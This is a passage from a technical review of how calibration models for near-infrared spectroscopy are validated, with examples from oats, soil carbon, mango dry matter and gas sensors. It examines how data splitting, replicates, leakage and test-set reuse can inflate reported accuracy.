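Duplex starts in the same way, but then takes the two remaining samples that are farthest apart and puts them in the test set. After that, it adds samples to the two sets in turn, each time taking the remaining sample that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set it will join.

Take nine invented samples, each with a reading at only one wavelength, and suppose the developer wants five for training and four for testing:

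| Reading | Kennard-Stone | Duplex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | train | train |
| 5 | train | **test** |
| 11 | **test** | train |
| 12 | **test** | train |
| 13 | **test** | **test** |
| 14 | train | train |
| 15 | **test** | **test** |
| 21 | train | **test** |
| 28 | train | train |

Kennard-Stone first selects 0 and 28, then 14, which is 14 units from both, then 21 and finally 5. The test samples all lie between 11 and 15, with training samples on both sides, and few are unusual. The duplex test set is harder because it runs from 5 to 21.

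Westad and Marini found the same pattern in real data. When they applied Kennard-Stone to the oats, the test set included almost none of the samples far from the main group. In a set of 654 pharmaceutical tablets that formed two clusters, the test set contained no tablets from the second cluster. They warn that Kennard-Stone can give over-optimistic results and generally prefer duplex, which kept a similar variety of samples in both sets. They also prefer duplex to a single random split, because random results on small data sets vary a lot unless the developer repeats the split, in their experience at least 30 times.

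Xu and Goodacre (2018), in *On Splitting Training and Validation Set*, measured the optimism with simulated classification data, using 1,000 further simulated samples as a blind test. Kennard-Stone and SPXY, a variant that also uses the reference values, generally overstated accuracy when more than half the samples went into training. In an easy problem with 30 samples, SPXY gave a support vector machine a validation accuracy of 100%, while none of the splitting methods they tried led to more than 91% on the blind samples. A test that is too easy for every candidate model can still rank them correctly, and the model settings chosen with these algorithms were mostly reasonable. Random cross-validation on the oats was worse for choosing a model because it favoured those with extra factors.

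A larger comparison, on drug compounds rather than spectra, also found that the split affected the accuracy estimate more than the model. Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026), in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*, applied 15 splitting methods to 15 data sets and checked each model on compounds that Merck had tested later. Kennard-Stone and its variants produced some of the best models, because their training sets covered the widest range, but also some of the most inflated scores. With SPXY, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was typically 0.22 higher on the internal test set than on the later compounds. The gap was only 0.02 when they grouped similar compounds with the k-means algorithm and held out whole groups. On the later compounds, the models from these two methods differed by only about 0.02.

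Comparing splits by their own test errors can therefore favour the split with the easiest test set. Sow, Sangaré and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Sample Selection Algorithms for Multivariate Calibration*, compared splits this way on 58 samples of paracetamol tablets. Kennard-Stone gave an RMSEP 24% lower than a random split, while duplex gave one 22% higher, and they recommend Kennard-Stone. But each algorithm had chosen different test samples, so the ranking may reflect only how difficult those samples were. A fair comparison would have required testing all the models on the same new tablets.

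These methods remain common. *Reframing preprocessing selection as model-internal calibration in near-infrared spectroscopy* (2026), a large benchmark, uses SPXY for every regression data set without its own external test set. Camacho advises developers to justify such sampling carefully, because samples in real use do not arrive this way.

Neither Kennard-Stone nor duplex keeps related samples together, because both use only the distances between spectra. With replicates, Kennard-Stone can be worse than a random split. Once it selects one scan of a sample, the other scan is very close to the training set, so the algorithm selects it late. If replicates are always more alike than scans of different samples, the algorithm takes one scan of every sample before it takes a second scan of any. With half the spectra in training, every test spectrum then has its replicate in the training set, compared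 with about half of them in a random split. Duplex also tends to separate replicates, since the second most distant pair of spectra is often the other two scans of the two most distant samples.

Some software can prevent this. *Automated Spectral Preprocessing via Bayesian Optimization for Chemometric Analysis of Milk Constituents* describes a version of Kennard-Stone that averages the replicates of each milk sample and then assigns the whole sample to training or test. In the program described in Eigenvector's *Automatic sample selection*, users have to label the replicates and tick a box to keep them together.

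Keeping replicates together does not separate harvests. If Westad and Marini had applied Kennard-Stone to all three years of oats, it would almost certainly have put some of the unusual 2008 samples in the training set, and the test would no longer have measured how well the model predicts a new year. The R function *kenStone*, described by Stevens and Ramirez-Lopez, can select whole groups of samples, so a developer could create a blocked split by defining each harvest as a group. The algorithm would still tend to put the most unusual harvests in the training set and test the model on more ordinary ones.

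## Soil carbon: random samples against new sites

Carbon-offset schemes pay farmers to store carbon in their soil, but measuring it in a laboratory is slow and expensive. A calibration model can estimate it within minutes from the visible and near-infrared light that a soil sample reflects. The oat models were tested on an unfamiliar harvest, whereas a soil model is more likely to be used at an unfamiliar site, where the minerals, climate and farming history may all differ. It usually has to estimate both organic carbon, which comes from decayed plants and other organisms, and inorganic carbon, which is found in carbonate minerals such as lime.

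### Six sites in Montana

Brown, Bricklemyer and Miller (2005), in *Validation requirements for diffuse reflectance soil characterization models with a case study*, collected samples from six sites with similar soils in north central Montana. They drew five random test sets, each with 30% of the samples, and trained PLS models on the rest. For organic carbon, the RMSEP was 1.09 to 1.27 grams per kilogram of soil (g/kg), only slightly above their estimate of the laboratory error, 1.07 g/kg. For inorganic carbon, it was 1.43 to 1.63 g/kg, compared with a laboratory error of 0.97 g/kg.

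These are very good results. If the laboratory's errors are independent of the model's, their squares add up, so the model itself contributed an error of only √(1.09² − 1.07²) to √(1.27² − 1.07²), or 0.2 to 0.7 g/kg of organic carbon. Brown and colleagues point out that a reader could take these results as evidence that the calibration is suitable for similar soils across the region.

They then predicted each site from the other five. The models failed completely at two sites and gave inconsistent results at a third, even though they had screened the samples for spectral similarity. *Comparing local vs. global visible and near-infrared (VisNIR) diffuse reflectance spectroscopy (DRS)* (Sankey, Brown and colleagues, 2008) reports errors across the six sites of 1.0 to 3.5 g/kg for organic carbon and 1.5 to 5.0 g/kg for inorganic carbon. At the easiest site, the model was therefore as accurate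 as in the random test. Someone at a seventh site could not have known how large an error to expect, because the screening had not identified the sites where the model would fail.

Steward's thesis on soils from the same region, *Diffuse Reflectance Spectroscopy for the Characterization of Calcareous Glacial Till Soils* (2006), reports an organic carbon error of 2.53 g/kg for all six sites together, about twice the random-split error. This ratio understates how much the model's error grew at new sites, because both figures include the laboratory's error. Without that part, the error was about 2.3 g/kg at new sites and 0.2 to 0.7 g/kg in the random tests.

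Brown and colleagues call the random test "pseudo-independent" because the test samples are not in the training set but are related to samples that are. With 284 samples from six sites, a random 30% test set leaves about 33 samples from each site in training. In the simple model described earlier, an RMSE of about 1.2 g/kg at known sites and 2.53 g/kg at new ones corresponds to site offsets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 g/kg. The real errors may be more complicated than an offset, since a calibration model can also overestimate or underestimate the differences between samples at a new site.

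### Other soils tested both ways

Random tests were common in soil research at the time. Steward's thesis lists nine studies of soil carbon that reported an independent test. Three used a random 30% of their samples, two did not say how they chose the test set, and only two, including the Montana study, held out whole sites. In one of the three random tests, the researchers blended five soils into 108 mixtures and set 32 of them aside. The test mixtures almost certainly contained the same soils as the training mixtures, so the squared correlation of 0.89 for organic carbon is weak evidence of how accurate the calibration would be on a different soil.

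The Montana results can be compared with results from the Great Plains and Texas. Sankey and colleagues cite a Great Plains study that predicted one site in Nebraska from 13 others. *In Situ Characterization of Soil Properties Using Visible Near-Infrared Diffuse Reflectance Spectroscopy* (Waiser, 2006) describes 72 soil cores from six Texas fields, with a random 30% of the cores held out. A later report, *Montana Cropland Enrolled Farm Fields Carbon Sequestration Field Sampling, Measurement, Monitoring* (Spangler, Bricklemyer and Brown, 2011), gives the results for these cores under both tests.

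| Soils | Quantity | Error at known sites (g/kg) | Error at new sites (g/kg) | Range across new sites (g/kg) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, six sites | organic carbon | 1.26 | 2.53 | 1.0–3.5 | 2.0 |
| Montana, six sites | inorganic carbon | 1.6 | 2.76 | 1.5–5.0 | 1.7 |
| Great Plains, 14 sites | organic carbon | 5.5 | 7.9 | one site | 1.4 |
| Great Plains, 14 sites | inorganic carbon | 3.1 | 4.4 | one site | 1.4 |
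| Texas, six fields | clay | 61 | 89 | 64–143 | 1.5 |
| Texas, six fields | organic carbon | 5.4 | 6.7 | 5.0–9.9 | 1.2 |

The Nebraska figures come from only 16 samples, so they are the least reliable in the table. In the Texas test, the random split kept each core whole, so samples from different depths of one core could not end up in both the training and test sets. The remaining gap must come from what the cores in a field have in common, or from the loss of a field's worth of training data. Keeping cores whole may be one reason the ratio for organic carbon was lower than in Montana, though the soils and scanning methods also differed.

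A larger data set makes the results of a random test more stable, but it doesn't make the test samples more independent of the training samples. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating validation strategies on the performance of soil property prediction*, used 17,272 spectra from LUCAS, a survey of soils across the European Union. With thousands of training samples, the method of choosing them hardly changed the results, and they concluded that one random split is enough for a data set of that size. With the 110 to 248 samples from a single French region, repeated random selection gave widely varying results, so they recommend cross-validation or repeated splits for data sets that small. They also chose their test sets at random, so this advice applies to new points within the surveyed area but not to a country outside the survey.

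### Twenty organic farms in Michigan

A project at Michigan State University tested handheld scanners on 20 organic farms. It measured potentially mineralisable nitrogen, which soil microbes can release for crops from organic matter, rather than carbon. The researchers took 12 samples from each farm, 240 in all, according to *Can low-cost NIR reflectometers predict Potential Mineralizable Nitrogen in organic farms?*, the final report to SARE, the US grant programme that funded the work. To get reference values, they kept soil under water without oxygen for seven days and measured the increase in ammonium. They averaged six scans of each sample before modelling, so scans of the same sample could not end up in both the training and test sets.

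They tested PLS models by random ten-fold cross-validation and by leaving out one farm at a time. The R² values below are from SARE's results table. The last column converts them to the ratio of the error on new farms to the error on random folds. This assumes that each R² covers all 240 samples, so the spread of the reference values cancels out and the ratio is √((1 − R² for new farms) / (1 − R² for random folds)).

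| Spectra | R², random ten-fold | R², one farm left out | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared, raw | 0.58 | 0.22 | 1.36 |
| Near-infrared, corrected for scattering | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Near-infrared, first derivative | 0.51 | −0.08 | 1.49 |
| Mid-infrared, full range | 0.40 | −0.21 | 1.41 |
| Mid-infrared, part of the range | 0.19 | −0.13 | 1.19 |
| Near- and mid-infrared combined | 0.13 | −0.29 | 1.22 |

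The report's text gives the best near-infrared result in the random test as 0.51 rather than 0.58, but 0.51 may be the first-derivative figure. On new farms, four of the six models had an R² below zero, meaning they did worse than predicting the mean, though all six had looked at least slightly useful in the random test.

The researchers interpret the random result as accuracy "within farms", but the test does not measure that. Nitrogen differed between farms but not detectably between the cover crops grown on them. In a random ten-fold test, about ten of the other 11 samples from a test sample's farm are in the training set. A model could therefore score well by matching a sample to its farm and predicting the farm's average, without distinguishing any two samples from the same farm. Soil spectra may well make this possible, since in Steward's data from six other Montana sites they clustered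 by site more than by any other soil characteristic. To measure accuracy within farms, the researchers could have calculated R² separately for each farm, against that farm's own mean.

The results for new farms may be slightly too pessimistic because the researchers chose the number of PLS factors by random cross-validation, even when testing the model on a farm left out of training. As with the oats, this can favour factors that help only on known farms. The researchers still judged the scanner too unreliable to promote and dropped a planned training programme for farmers.

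### Preprocessing before the split

Leakage can also occur within a single field, through calculations made before the split. *Overfitting due to data leakage in soil sensor calibration* (Correa, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2025) examines two such calculations on 159 samples from one field in Brandenburg, Germany. The sampling points lay 15 metres apart along three parallel lines.

Principal component analysis, like PLS, compresses spectra into a few components, but it doesn't use the reference values. Each component is a weighted sum of the readings across wavelengths, chosen to vary as much as possible among the samples. If a developer runs it on all the spectra, the test spectra help determine the components used to train the model.

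The other was kriging, a method of spatial interpolation. A near-infrared sensor pulled through the soil by a tractor had recorded 18,906 readings, but few were exactly where the researchers had taken samples. Kriging estimates the spectrum at each sampling point as a weighted average of nearby readings, with weights that depend on how quickly the similarity between readings declines with distance. The estimated spectra at two neighbouring sampling points can therefore draw on many of the same readings and share some of their noise, even when one point is in the training set and the other is in the test set.

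The researchers compared several procedures by ten-fold cross-validation. For every kriging model, they calculated the components within the training folds and tuned how many to use.

| Procedure | R², total nitrogen | R², organic carbon | R², pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Laboratory scans* | | | |
| Components from all samples, 15 kept | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Components from training samples only, 15 kept | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.01 |
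| Components from training samples only, number tuned | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| *Field scans* | | | |
| Kriging on the whole field before the split | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Kriging separately for training and test sets | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Kriging separately for every fold | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

Correa and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to leakage, but this is hard to accept because the third procedure, like the second, had no such leakage and did at least as well as the first. They say the second failed because its number of components was not tuned, but the first also kept 15 components and fitted its training data about equally well. Including about 16 test spectra with 143 others should not change the components much either. A fault in how the software converted the test spectra seems more likely. For example, if it calculated new components from the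 test set, their order and signs need not have matched those in training, and the regression weights would have been meaningless. This would fit the article's statement that "new and independent preprocessing steps are applied on the test set". The experiment therefore gives no reliable estimate of the effect of leakage from principal component analysis, which was probably small here.

The kriging results are more plausible. When the researchers interpolated each fold separately instead of the whole field, RMSE rose from 0.17 to 0.20 percentage points for organic carbon and from 0.38 to 0.48 for pH, ratios of about 1.2 and 1.3. For nitrogen, both errors round to 0.02 percentage points, and R² fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. The increase for carbon is small compared with the variation between folds.

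Some of this increase may not be due to leakage. The article suggests that each fold's interpolation used only part of the sensor readings, which would make the estimated spectra noisier. This could also explain why interpolating the training and test sets separately gave the worst results of the three, since the model would have been trained on spectra estimated from many readings and tested on spectra estimated from few. Correa and colleagues instead attribute this result to the tuning, which still used folds that shared an interpolation. All these procedures split the same field at random, so none of them estimates the error in another field. The article mentions spatial blocks as a remedy but also cites evidence that they can make a map look less accurate than it is, a dispute covered below under satellite models.

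### What local samples recover

If a model fails at a new site, its users can analyse some local samples in the laboratory and retrain it. Brown and colleagues found that separate local calibrations would have required laboratory analysis of about 20 to 35% of their 284 samples, or roughly 57 to 99. They warn that the cost could be prohibitive for many applications.

A cheaper approach is to add a few local samples to a large existing library. Sankey and colleagues used a library of up to 4,184 samples from several continents, none of them from the three Montana test sites. They kept samples from the same soil profile together, and at Rock Creek they held out whole clusters of profiles.

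| Site | Quantity | RMSEP, library only (g/kg) | RMSEP, library and local samples (g/kg) | RMSEP, local samples only (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBar ranch | organic carbon | 7.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Decker/Bales ranch | organic carbon | 7.8 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Rock Creek forest | organic carbon | 32.6 | 26.2 | 29.4 |
| BBar ranch | clay | 96.2 | 95.4 | 108.5 |
| Decker/Bales ranch | clay | 123.1 | 102.5 | 137.6 |
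| Rock Creek forest | clay | 65.1 | 56.3 | 49.2 |

Adding local samples to the library always reduced the error, by between 1% and almost half. The largest improvement, at BBar, is uncertain because the site had only 52 samples and one of them contained 107.6 g/kg of organic carbon, compared with a median of 4.4. For clay at Rock Creek, which had 210 local training samples, predictions were worse with the library than with local samples alone. Using only library soils from profiles with carbonates helped at Decker/Bales but raised the error for organic carbon at BBar, so a more similar library is not always better.

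Steward's thesis reports larger gains from fewer samples. A PLS model trained on five Montana farms had an RMSE of 3.12 g/kg for organic carbon on the sixth. Adding two soil cores from the sixth farm (at most eight samples) reduced this error to 2.15 and the error for inorganic carbon from 6.32 to 2.81. Adding another 404 samples from other farms in the region raised the errors to 2.26 and 3.43. Grinding the soil to a fine powder worked as well as the two cores for organic carbon, with an error of 2.02 and no local samples, but it made the predictions of inorganic carbon worse.

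Part of Steward's improvement may have come from an easier test set. The cores added to training were those whose spectra differed most from those of the other farms, so the remaining test samples were more typical. Removing these cores did not make the test much easier for a second model, which used boosted regression trees and the global library. Its error for inorganic carbon was about 4.0 both without local cores and with two. But tree models average training values and do not extrapolate as PLS does, so they may have predicted the unusual cores better from the start.

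Spangler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the local samples at random. They predicted soil properties in each of eight Montana wheat fields from the other seven, then added samples from the field itself. With nine local samples, the error for organic carbon in laboratory scans fell only from 2.8 to 2.6 g/kg. The carbon content had a standard deviation of 3.2 g/kg, so neither model was much better than predicting the average. Local samples helped more with clay, where seven of them reduced the error from 62.4 to 51.6 g/kg.

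This kind of test matches the intended use if every new customer will supply a few local samples. A random split of the same data also puts samples from the test field in the training set, but too many to match that use. With about 96 samples per field for organic carbon, a random ten-fold test would leave about 86 from each field in training, far more than the nine that a farmer might pay to have analysed.

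## Mango dry matter: new seasons and a reused test set

Mango growers use dry matter, the share of a fruit's fresh weight that remains after oven drying, to decide when to pick. Dry matter is largely carbohydrate, so it also indicates how good the ripe fruit will taste. The oven test destroys the fruit, but a handheld near-infrared meter doesn't. A calibration model for such a meter has to work in seasons that its developers haven't seen. Several teams have tested mango models on the same held-out season, so their results are also relevant to how long an external test set stays independent. All errors below are in percentage points of dry matter unless stated otherwise.

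### Four seasons of fruit

For *Achieving robustness across season, location and cultivar for a NIRS model*, Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2020) collected 4,675 samples over four seasons, from ten cultivars and two growing regions. They grouped samples by harvest population for cross-validation, so that fruit picked together stayed in the same fold, and reserved the fourth season, 2018, as an external test set. The public data contain 10,243 spectra from 2015 to 2017 for training and 1,448 from 2018 for testing.

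That is about 2.5 spectra per fruit. According to the data set's page, *Mango DMC and NIR spectra* (2026), the researchers scanned each fruit twice and scanned 744 samples at three temperatures, roughly 15, 25 and 35 °C. In the February 2026 version, the data's owners warn against combining all the seasons and splitting them at random, because replicate spectra would appear in both the training and test sets. Keeping replicates together would not be enough, because a random split would still put fruit from the same harvest in both sets. The owners also ask anyone who defines a new split to state it clearly and not to compare their results with the original ones.

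The replicate scans are easy to overlook. *Machine learning and deep learning models applied to identification and classification*, a study that sorts the fruit by variety, describes the 11,691 spectra as coming from 11,691 mangoes. A developer who believed that would have no reason to keep all the scans of one fruit in the same set.

### A random third against the 2018 season

Dirks and Poole (2022), in *Automatic Neural Network Hyperparameter Optimization for Extrapolation*, report the error of one convolutional network on both a random test set and a new season. A convolutional network is a neural network whose first layer slides a short row of weights along the spectrum and so responds to the local shape of the curve. Mishra and Passos (2021), in *A synergistic use of chemometrics and deep learning improved the predictive performance*, had tuned this one for these data, using an architecture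 that Cui and Fearn published in 2018. When trained on a random two thirds of the 2015–2017 spectra, it had an average error of 0.609 on the remaining third and 0.843 on the 2018 season, an error ratio of 1.38.

Several things besides related samples contribute to this ratio. The random third also determined when training stopped, and Mishra and Passos had used such a third to choose the network's settings, so it was not an independent test even for known seasons. They had also removed about 3% of the training-season spectra as outliers, while Dirks and Poole kept the whole 2018 set. Outliers probably explain only a little of the gap, since Mishra and Passos's best error fell only from 0.79 to 0.75 when they removed 35 of the 1,448 test spectra. The 2018 fruit also had more dry matter on average (17.0% against 16.2%), so high values were more common in the test set than in the training data.

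Studies that added some 2018 fruit to the training data suggest that the season was not inherently difficult. *Realizing transfer learning for updating deep learning models of spectral data* (Mishra and Passos, 2021) and *A deep learning approach to improving spectral analysis of fruit quality* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) both proposed updating a trained network with samples from the new conditions. The results are listed in the slides for Walsh's 2024 thesis on the mango data, *Deep Learning in Estimation of Fruit Attributes Using Near Infrared Spectroscopy*. Yang and colleagues' network had an error of 1.0 after an update with 5% of the 2018 data, 0.79 with 10% and 0.71 with 20%. Mishra and Passos reached 0.58 with 60%, slightly below the 0.609 for a random third of the earlier seasons. Some of this improvement may come from replicates, if one scan of a fruit was in the training set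 and the other in the test set. The 0.58 estimates the error for more fruit from a season that has already been sampled heavily, and few growers will have done that sampling at the start of a harvest.

A developer could have anticipated the seasonal error without any fruit from 2018. Dirks and Poole also sorted the 2015–2017 spectra by date and held out the latest third. An ensemble of 40 copies of the network, each trained from a different random start, had an average error of 0.792 on that third. The corresponding ensemble tested on 2018 fruit had an error of 0.790. This agreement is closer than one should generally expect, because the second ensemble was trained on fruit from throughout the three earlier seasons, while the first ensemble's training data included only about a third of the 2017 spectra.

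### The record on the 2018 season

The table lists the main published errors on the 2018 fruit. Anderson and colleagues added the local model and the ensemble in a second paper in 2021.

| Year | Model | RMSEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | one PLS model for all fruit | 1.01 |
| 2020 | separate PLS models by cultivar or ripeness stage | 0.88 |
| 2020 | neural network | 0.89 |
| 2021 | best single local model | 0.88 |
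| 2021 | ensemble of three model types | 0.84 |
| 2021 | convolutional network | 0.79 |
| 2024 | convolutional network | 0.77 |

Mishra and Passos ended their article by encouraging readers to use the data to get below 0.79. They had not used the 2018 fruit to tune their own network. But a team that sees the published errors starts from the methods that did well on those fruit and publishes if it does better. After several rounds, the published methods have been partly selected for doing well on the 2018 fruit, even if nobody has trained on spectra from that season. Walsh's slides count ten publications that use the data.

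Chance in training accounts for some of the later gains. A neural network starts from random weights, so each training run gives a slightly different result. Dirks and Poole trained Mishra and Passos's network 2,000 times, and 95% of the runs had errors on the 2018 fruit between 0.789 and 0.896. The published 0.79 is at the lucky end of this range, and the average of 0.843 is no better than the 2021 ensemble's error, which was 0.839 before rounding. The range implies a standard deviation of about 0.027, so a developer who trained the network ten times and kept the run with the lowest test error would on average report an error about 0.04 below the mean without improving the method.

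The improvement to 0.77 comes from Walsh, Neupane and Li (2024), in *Evaluation of 1D convolutional neural network in estimation of mango dry matter*. They compared the earlier model types on the same training and test data and found the improvement over the previous best statistically significant. They also measured a standard deviation of 0.02 across 50 convolutional networks with different random starts, and recommend that others report this variation. A significance test on the 2018 fruit can show that one model predicts that season better than another, but it cannot account for differences between seasons.

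### A further season

Walsh and colleagues then tested their models on a new season of fruit. The errors were much larger for all three types. They also report the bias, the average difference between prediction and reference value, which allows the error to be divided into a constant offset and the scatter around it:

RMSEP² = bias² + scatter²

| Model | RMSEP | Bias | Scatter (calculated) | Share of squared error due to bias |
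|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.18 | 0.16 | 1.17 | 2% |
| PLS | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 70% |
| Neural network | 2.62 | 2.36 | 1.14 | 81% |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is more robust, which is right if a grower uses the models without adjustment. But PLS had the smallest scatter, and an offset is easy to correct. If the grower oven-dried 20 fruit from the new season and subtracted the PLS model's average error on them from its later predictions, its expected RMSE would be about 1.03 × √(1 + 1/20), or 1.06, lower than the convolutional network's 1.18. This assumes that the offset is the same throughout the season. If it varies between harvests, the 20 fruit would have to come from many harvests and the correction would work less well.

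The new season was clearly harder in at least one respect, with a bias of 1.56. On the 2018 fruit, Anderson and colleagues report an RMSEP of 1.014 and a scatter of 1.012 for their global PLS model, so its bias was below 0.1. Reuse of the 2018 test set can hardly explain the new season's bias, because a plain PLS model was the starting point for the repeated attempts to lower the record error. Instrument drift or a change in the fruit could cause such an offset, but the 2018 results showed no sign of one. A test set of 1,448 spectra from one season provides only one independent case for a claim about new seasons.

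The convolutional network's error is harder to explain. Bias added little to it, but the network's scatter rose from at most 0.77 to 1.17, while that of PLS stayed at about 1.0 in both seasons. Researchers had spent years selecting networks on the 2018 fruit, which could have favoured those that fitted details of that season. Alternatively, a flexible model may make irregular errors on unfamiliar fruit where PLS makes a constant one, and this would happen even if nobody had reused the test set.

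Dirks and Poole's searches give a rough idea of how much selection alone can lower the test error. They ran six automatic searches of about 2,000 network configurations each. The configuration that did best on the 2018 fruit, as an ensemble, had an error of 0.766, but they rejected it as probably overfitted to the test set. The best ensemble chosen without looking at 2018 had an average error of 0.796. Choosing by the test season therefore lowered the error by about 0.03, compared with the rise of 0.41 that Walsh and colleagues saw in the new season. The test error could be too low by more than 0.03 if the chosen network did worse than the others in a different year. The published teams also had more freedom, since they could change the preprocessing, the treatment of outliers and the type of model, while these searches varied only five settings.

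Reusing the test set is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, but Walsh and colleagues' results do not show how much it contributed. Settling that would require training the early and late record-holding models on the same fruit and testing them on several new seasons. If the gains made on the 2018 fruit shrank in every new season, that would point to reuse. If they shrank in some seasons and grew in others, differences between seasons would be the likelier cause.

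Walsh's thesis provides a second case, covering over 85,000 spectra and many instruments. Walsh trained models on three seasons and tested them on the next two, where an untuned convolutional network had an error of 1.24. Tuning its preprocessing and wavelengths reduced this to 0.93. Also tuning its structure improved the fit to the training data but raised the test error slightly, to 0.96. The tuned neural network also had an error of 0.96, and PLS had 1.19. Walsh then retrained the three tuned models on all five seasons and tested them on two more. The convolutional network's error rose to 1.37 and the neural network's to 1.24, while the PLS error fell to 0.93.

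PLS did better on these last two seasons than on the previous two, so the later seasons cannot have been harder for every model, although the larger training set may have helped PLS. Walsh concludes that the networks were overfitted after optimisation and also points to new variation in the last two seasons. The convolutional network lost everything it had gained from tuning, as one would expect if the tuning had suited only the seasons already seen.

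### Fruit from Brazil on a second instrument

The season is one of several conditions that may change when a mango model is used. In *Deep chemometrics* (2021), Mishra and Passos tested their models on 540 Brazilian mangoes from the 2020 harvest, which they bought in the Netherlands. They measured the fruit with a different unit of the same meter. To vary the ripeness, they kept the mangoes at 12, 17 or 23 °C for a week, then brought them all to 23 °C before scanning. After they removed outliers, 510 spectra remained, one per fruit.

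The convolutional network's error rose from 0.787 on the 2018 season to 1.053 on the new mangoes. The PLS error fell to 0.754, from the 0.95 to 0.99 reported for the 2018 fruit in the earlier article. An external test set is therefore not always harder than the last one, even with a new instrument and fruit from another continent. The new mangoes came from one vendor, belonged to two cultivars and were scanned at the same temperature, and their dry matter was within the range of the training data. Because the instrument, origin, season and storage changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them raised the network's error.

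Mishra and Passos suspected both the instrument and their own random tuning set, so they tuned new networks on the whole 2018 season. This left three candidates with the same regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) but different kernel widths or batch sizes. Their errors on the Brazilian fruit were 1.053, 0.814 and 0.619. A PLS model retrained on all four seasons beat two of them, with an error of 0.68. Mishra and Passos continued with the third network because it had performed best.

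At that point the Brazilian fruit was no longer an independent test set. The average error of the three candidates was 0.83, which is a fairer estimate of the error a user would get by picking one without reference values for the new fruit. One season of tuning data had narrowed the choice to three networks but was not enough to identify the good one.

They then updated the chosen network with 60% of the Brazilian fruit, about 300 mangoes, and its error on the other 40% fell to 0.518. The improvement levelled off at about 150 mangoes. A PLS model trained only on the new fruit had an error of 0.598, and one trained on both old and new fruit had an error of 0.663. The network's advantage is probably a little overstated, because they had already used the fruit in the final test to help select the network. All the fruit came from the same purchase, so these errors apply to other mangoes from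 that batch, not to the next shipment.

### Whether the split decides which model wins

Passos, who helped to tune the network, has since written *Convolutional Neural Networks in Vis-NIR Chemometrics* (Passos, 2026), a review without new data that tries to explain why studies of spectra disagree about almost every aspect of network design. He argues that a random split tends to favour flexible networks because they can exploit similarities between related samples more efficiently than simple models can. He also argues that tuning on a random split selects the settings that do this best. Two studies that split their data differently can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network. Passos calls validation design a "hidden hyperparameter" (a hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses and the algorithm does not fit).

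Dirks and Poole provide the best evidence for the claim about tuning. They used an automatic search to choose the network's settings by its error on one of three tuning sets. They then trained every chosen network on the same random two thirds of the 2015–2017 spectra and tested it on the 2018 spectra, so the networks differed only in their settings.

| Tuning set | Average RMSEP on 2018, single networks |
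|---|---|
| a random third of the 2015–2017 spectra | 1.01 |
| the latest third | about 0.88 |
| the whole 2017 season | about 0.88 |

Random tuning raised the error by about 15%. As the search found settings with lower errors on the random third, the error on the 2018 fruit fell at first but then began to rise. With the later tuning sets, the two errors fell together. The same effect favoured two extra factors in the oat models when Westad and Marini ignored the harvest year.

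However, a random tuning set does less harm when the developer doesn't simply minimise the error on it. Mishra and Passos had also tuned on a random third, but they looked for settings that gave similar training and tuning errors. Their network had an average error of 0.843 on the 2018 fruit, lower than any single network from the automatic searches. The automatic search did about as well only when Dirks and Poole tuned ensembles on the latest third, which gave an error of 0.796, compared with 0.790 for an ensemble of Mishra and Passos's network. Tuning ensembles on the 2017 season made the result worse, possibly because it left fewer spectra for training.

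All the candidates in these searches were convolutional networks of similar design, so the searches show that the split can change the best settings, but not that it can change whether a network or PLS predicts better. For the second claim, Passos relies on results such as the network's failure on the Brazilian fruit, where the ranking reversed between two external test sets, the 2018 season and the 2020 purchase. The ranking also reversed without a random split in two other cases. In Walsh's thesis, it reversed between one pair of held-out seasons and the next, and in Walsh and colleagues' new season, PLS overtook the ordinary neural network, which had been ahead of it in 2018.

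The mango studies therefore support the claim that the choice of test fruit can change which model predicts best, even when all the test fruit comes from outside the training seasons. This is broader than Passos's claim about random splits. Passos recommends blocking by whatever will change in use, such as the season or instrument, which removes the advantage of having related samples in the training and test sets. But a single held-out season can still favour one type of model by chance. A developer choosing between PLS and a network needs several held-out seasons to check whether the same model does best in most of them.

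Passos, citing Walsh and colleagues, also says that preprocessing seemed unnecessary within the training domain but became critical in a new season. In their comparison, the convolutional network was only slightly better than the ordinary one when both received just the second derivative of each spectrum. It was clearly better only when it received several differently preprocessed copies of the spectrum, placed end to end. An advantage reported for one type of network may therefore come from its preprocessing.

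*Leakage-safe and repeat-stable reduced-band selection for VIS–NIR spectral regression* (2026), a study of mango sugar, kept all of a fruit's spectra in the same set, as Passos recommends. It used 1,360 spectra from images of 340 fruits in 68 groups, assigned each whole group to either training or test, and repeated the split ten times. The reference values came from matched fruits in the same group, so splitting by fruit alone would have put related reference values in both sets.

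The average error was 2.42 °Brix (roughly percent sugar), with a standard deviation of 0.27 between splits. A single split could easily have made the model look 10% better or worse, which is more than the difference between many competing models. According to the study, splits that ignore the groups can inflate performance, but it reports no error for a random split of the same spectra, so it does not show by how much. Its groups came from one ripening experiment with three cultivars, so the error of 2.42 °Brix applies to new groups of fruit under those conditions. A new season would need its own test.

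## Gas sensors: a gas recognised before it was released

The mango models lost accuracy in new seasons, but their predictions were based on light that had interacted with the fruit. In a widely used set of gas-sensor recordings, a classifier identified the correct gas 94.3% of the time from readings taken before the gas was released. The models in this section identify a substance instead of measuring a quantity, so their accuracy is the share of recordings to which they assign the correct gas.

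### Metal oxide sensors and drift

A metal oxide sensor contains a heated film that binds oxygen from the air to its surface. Many gases react with this oxygen and change the film's electrical resistance, so one sensor's resistance alone cannot identify a gas. Engineers therefore combine several kinds of sensor in an array, known as an electronic nose, and train a model to recognise the pattern of resistances that each gas produces.

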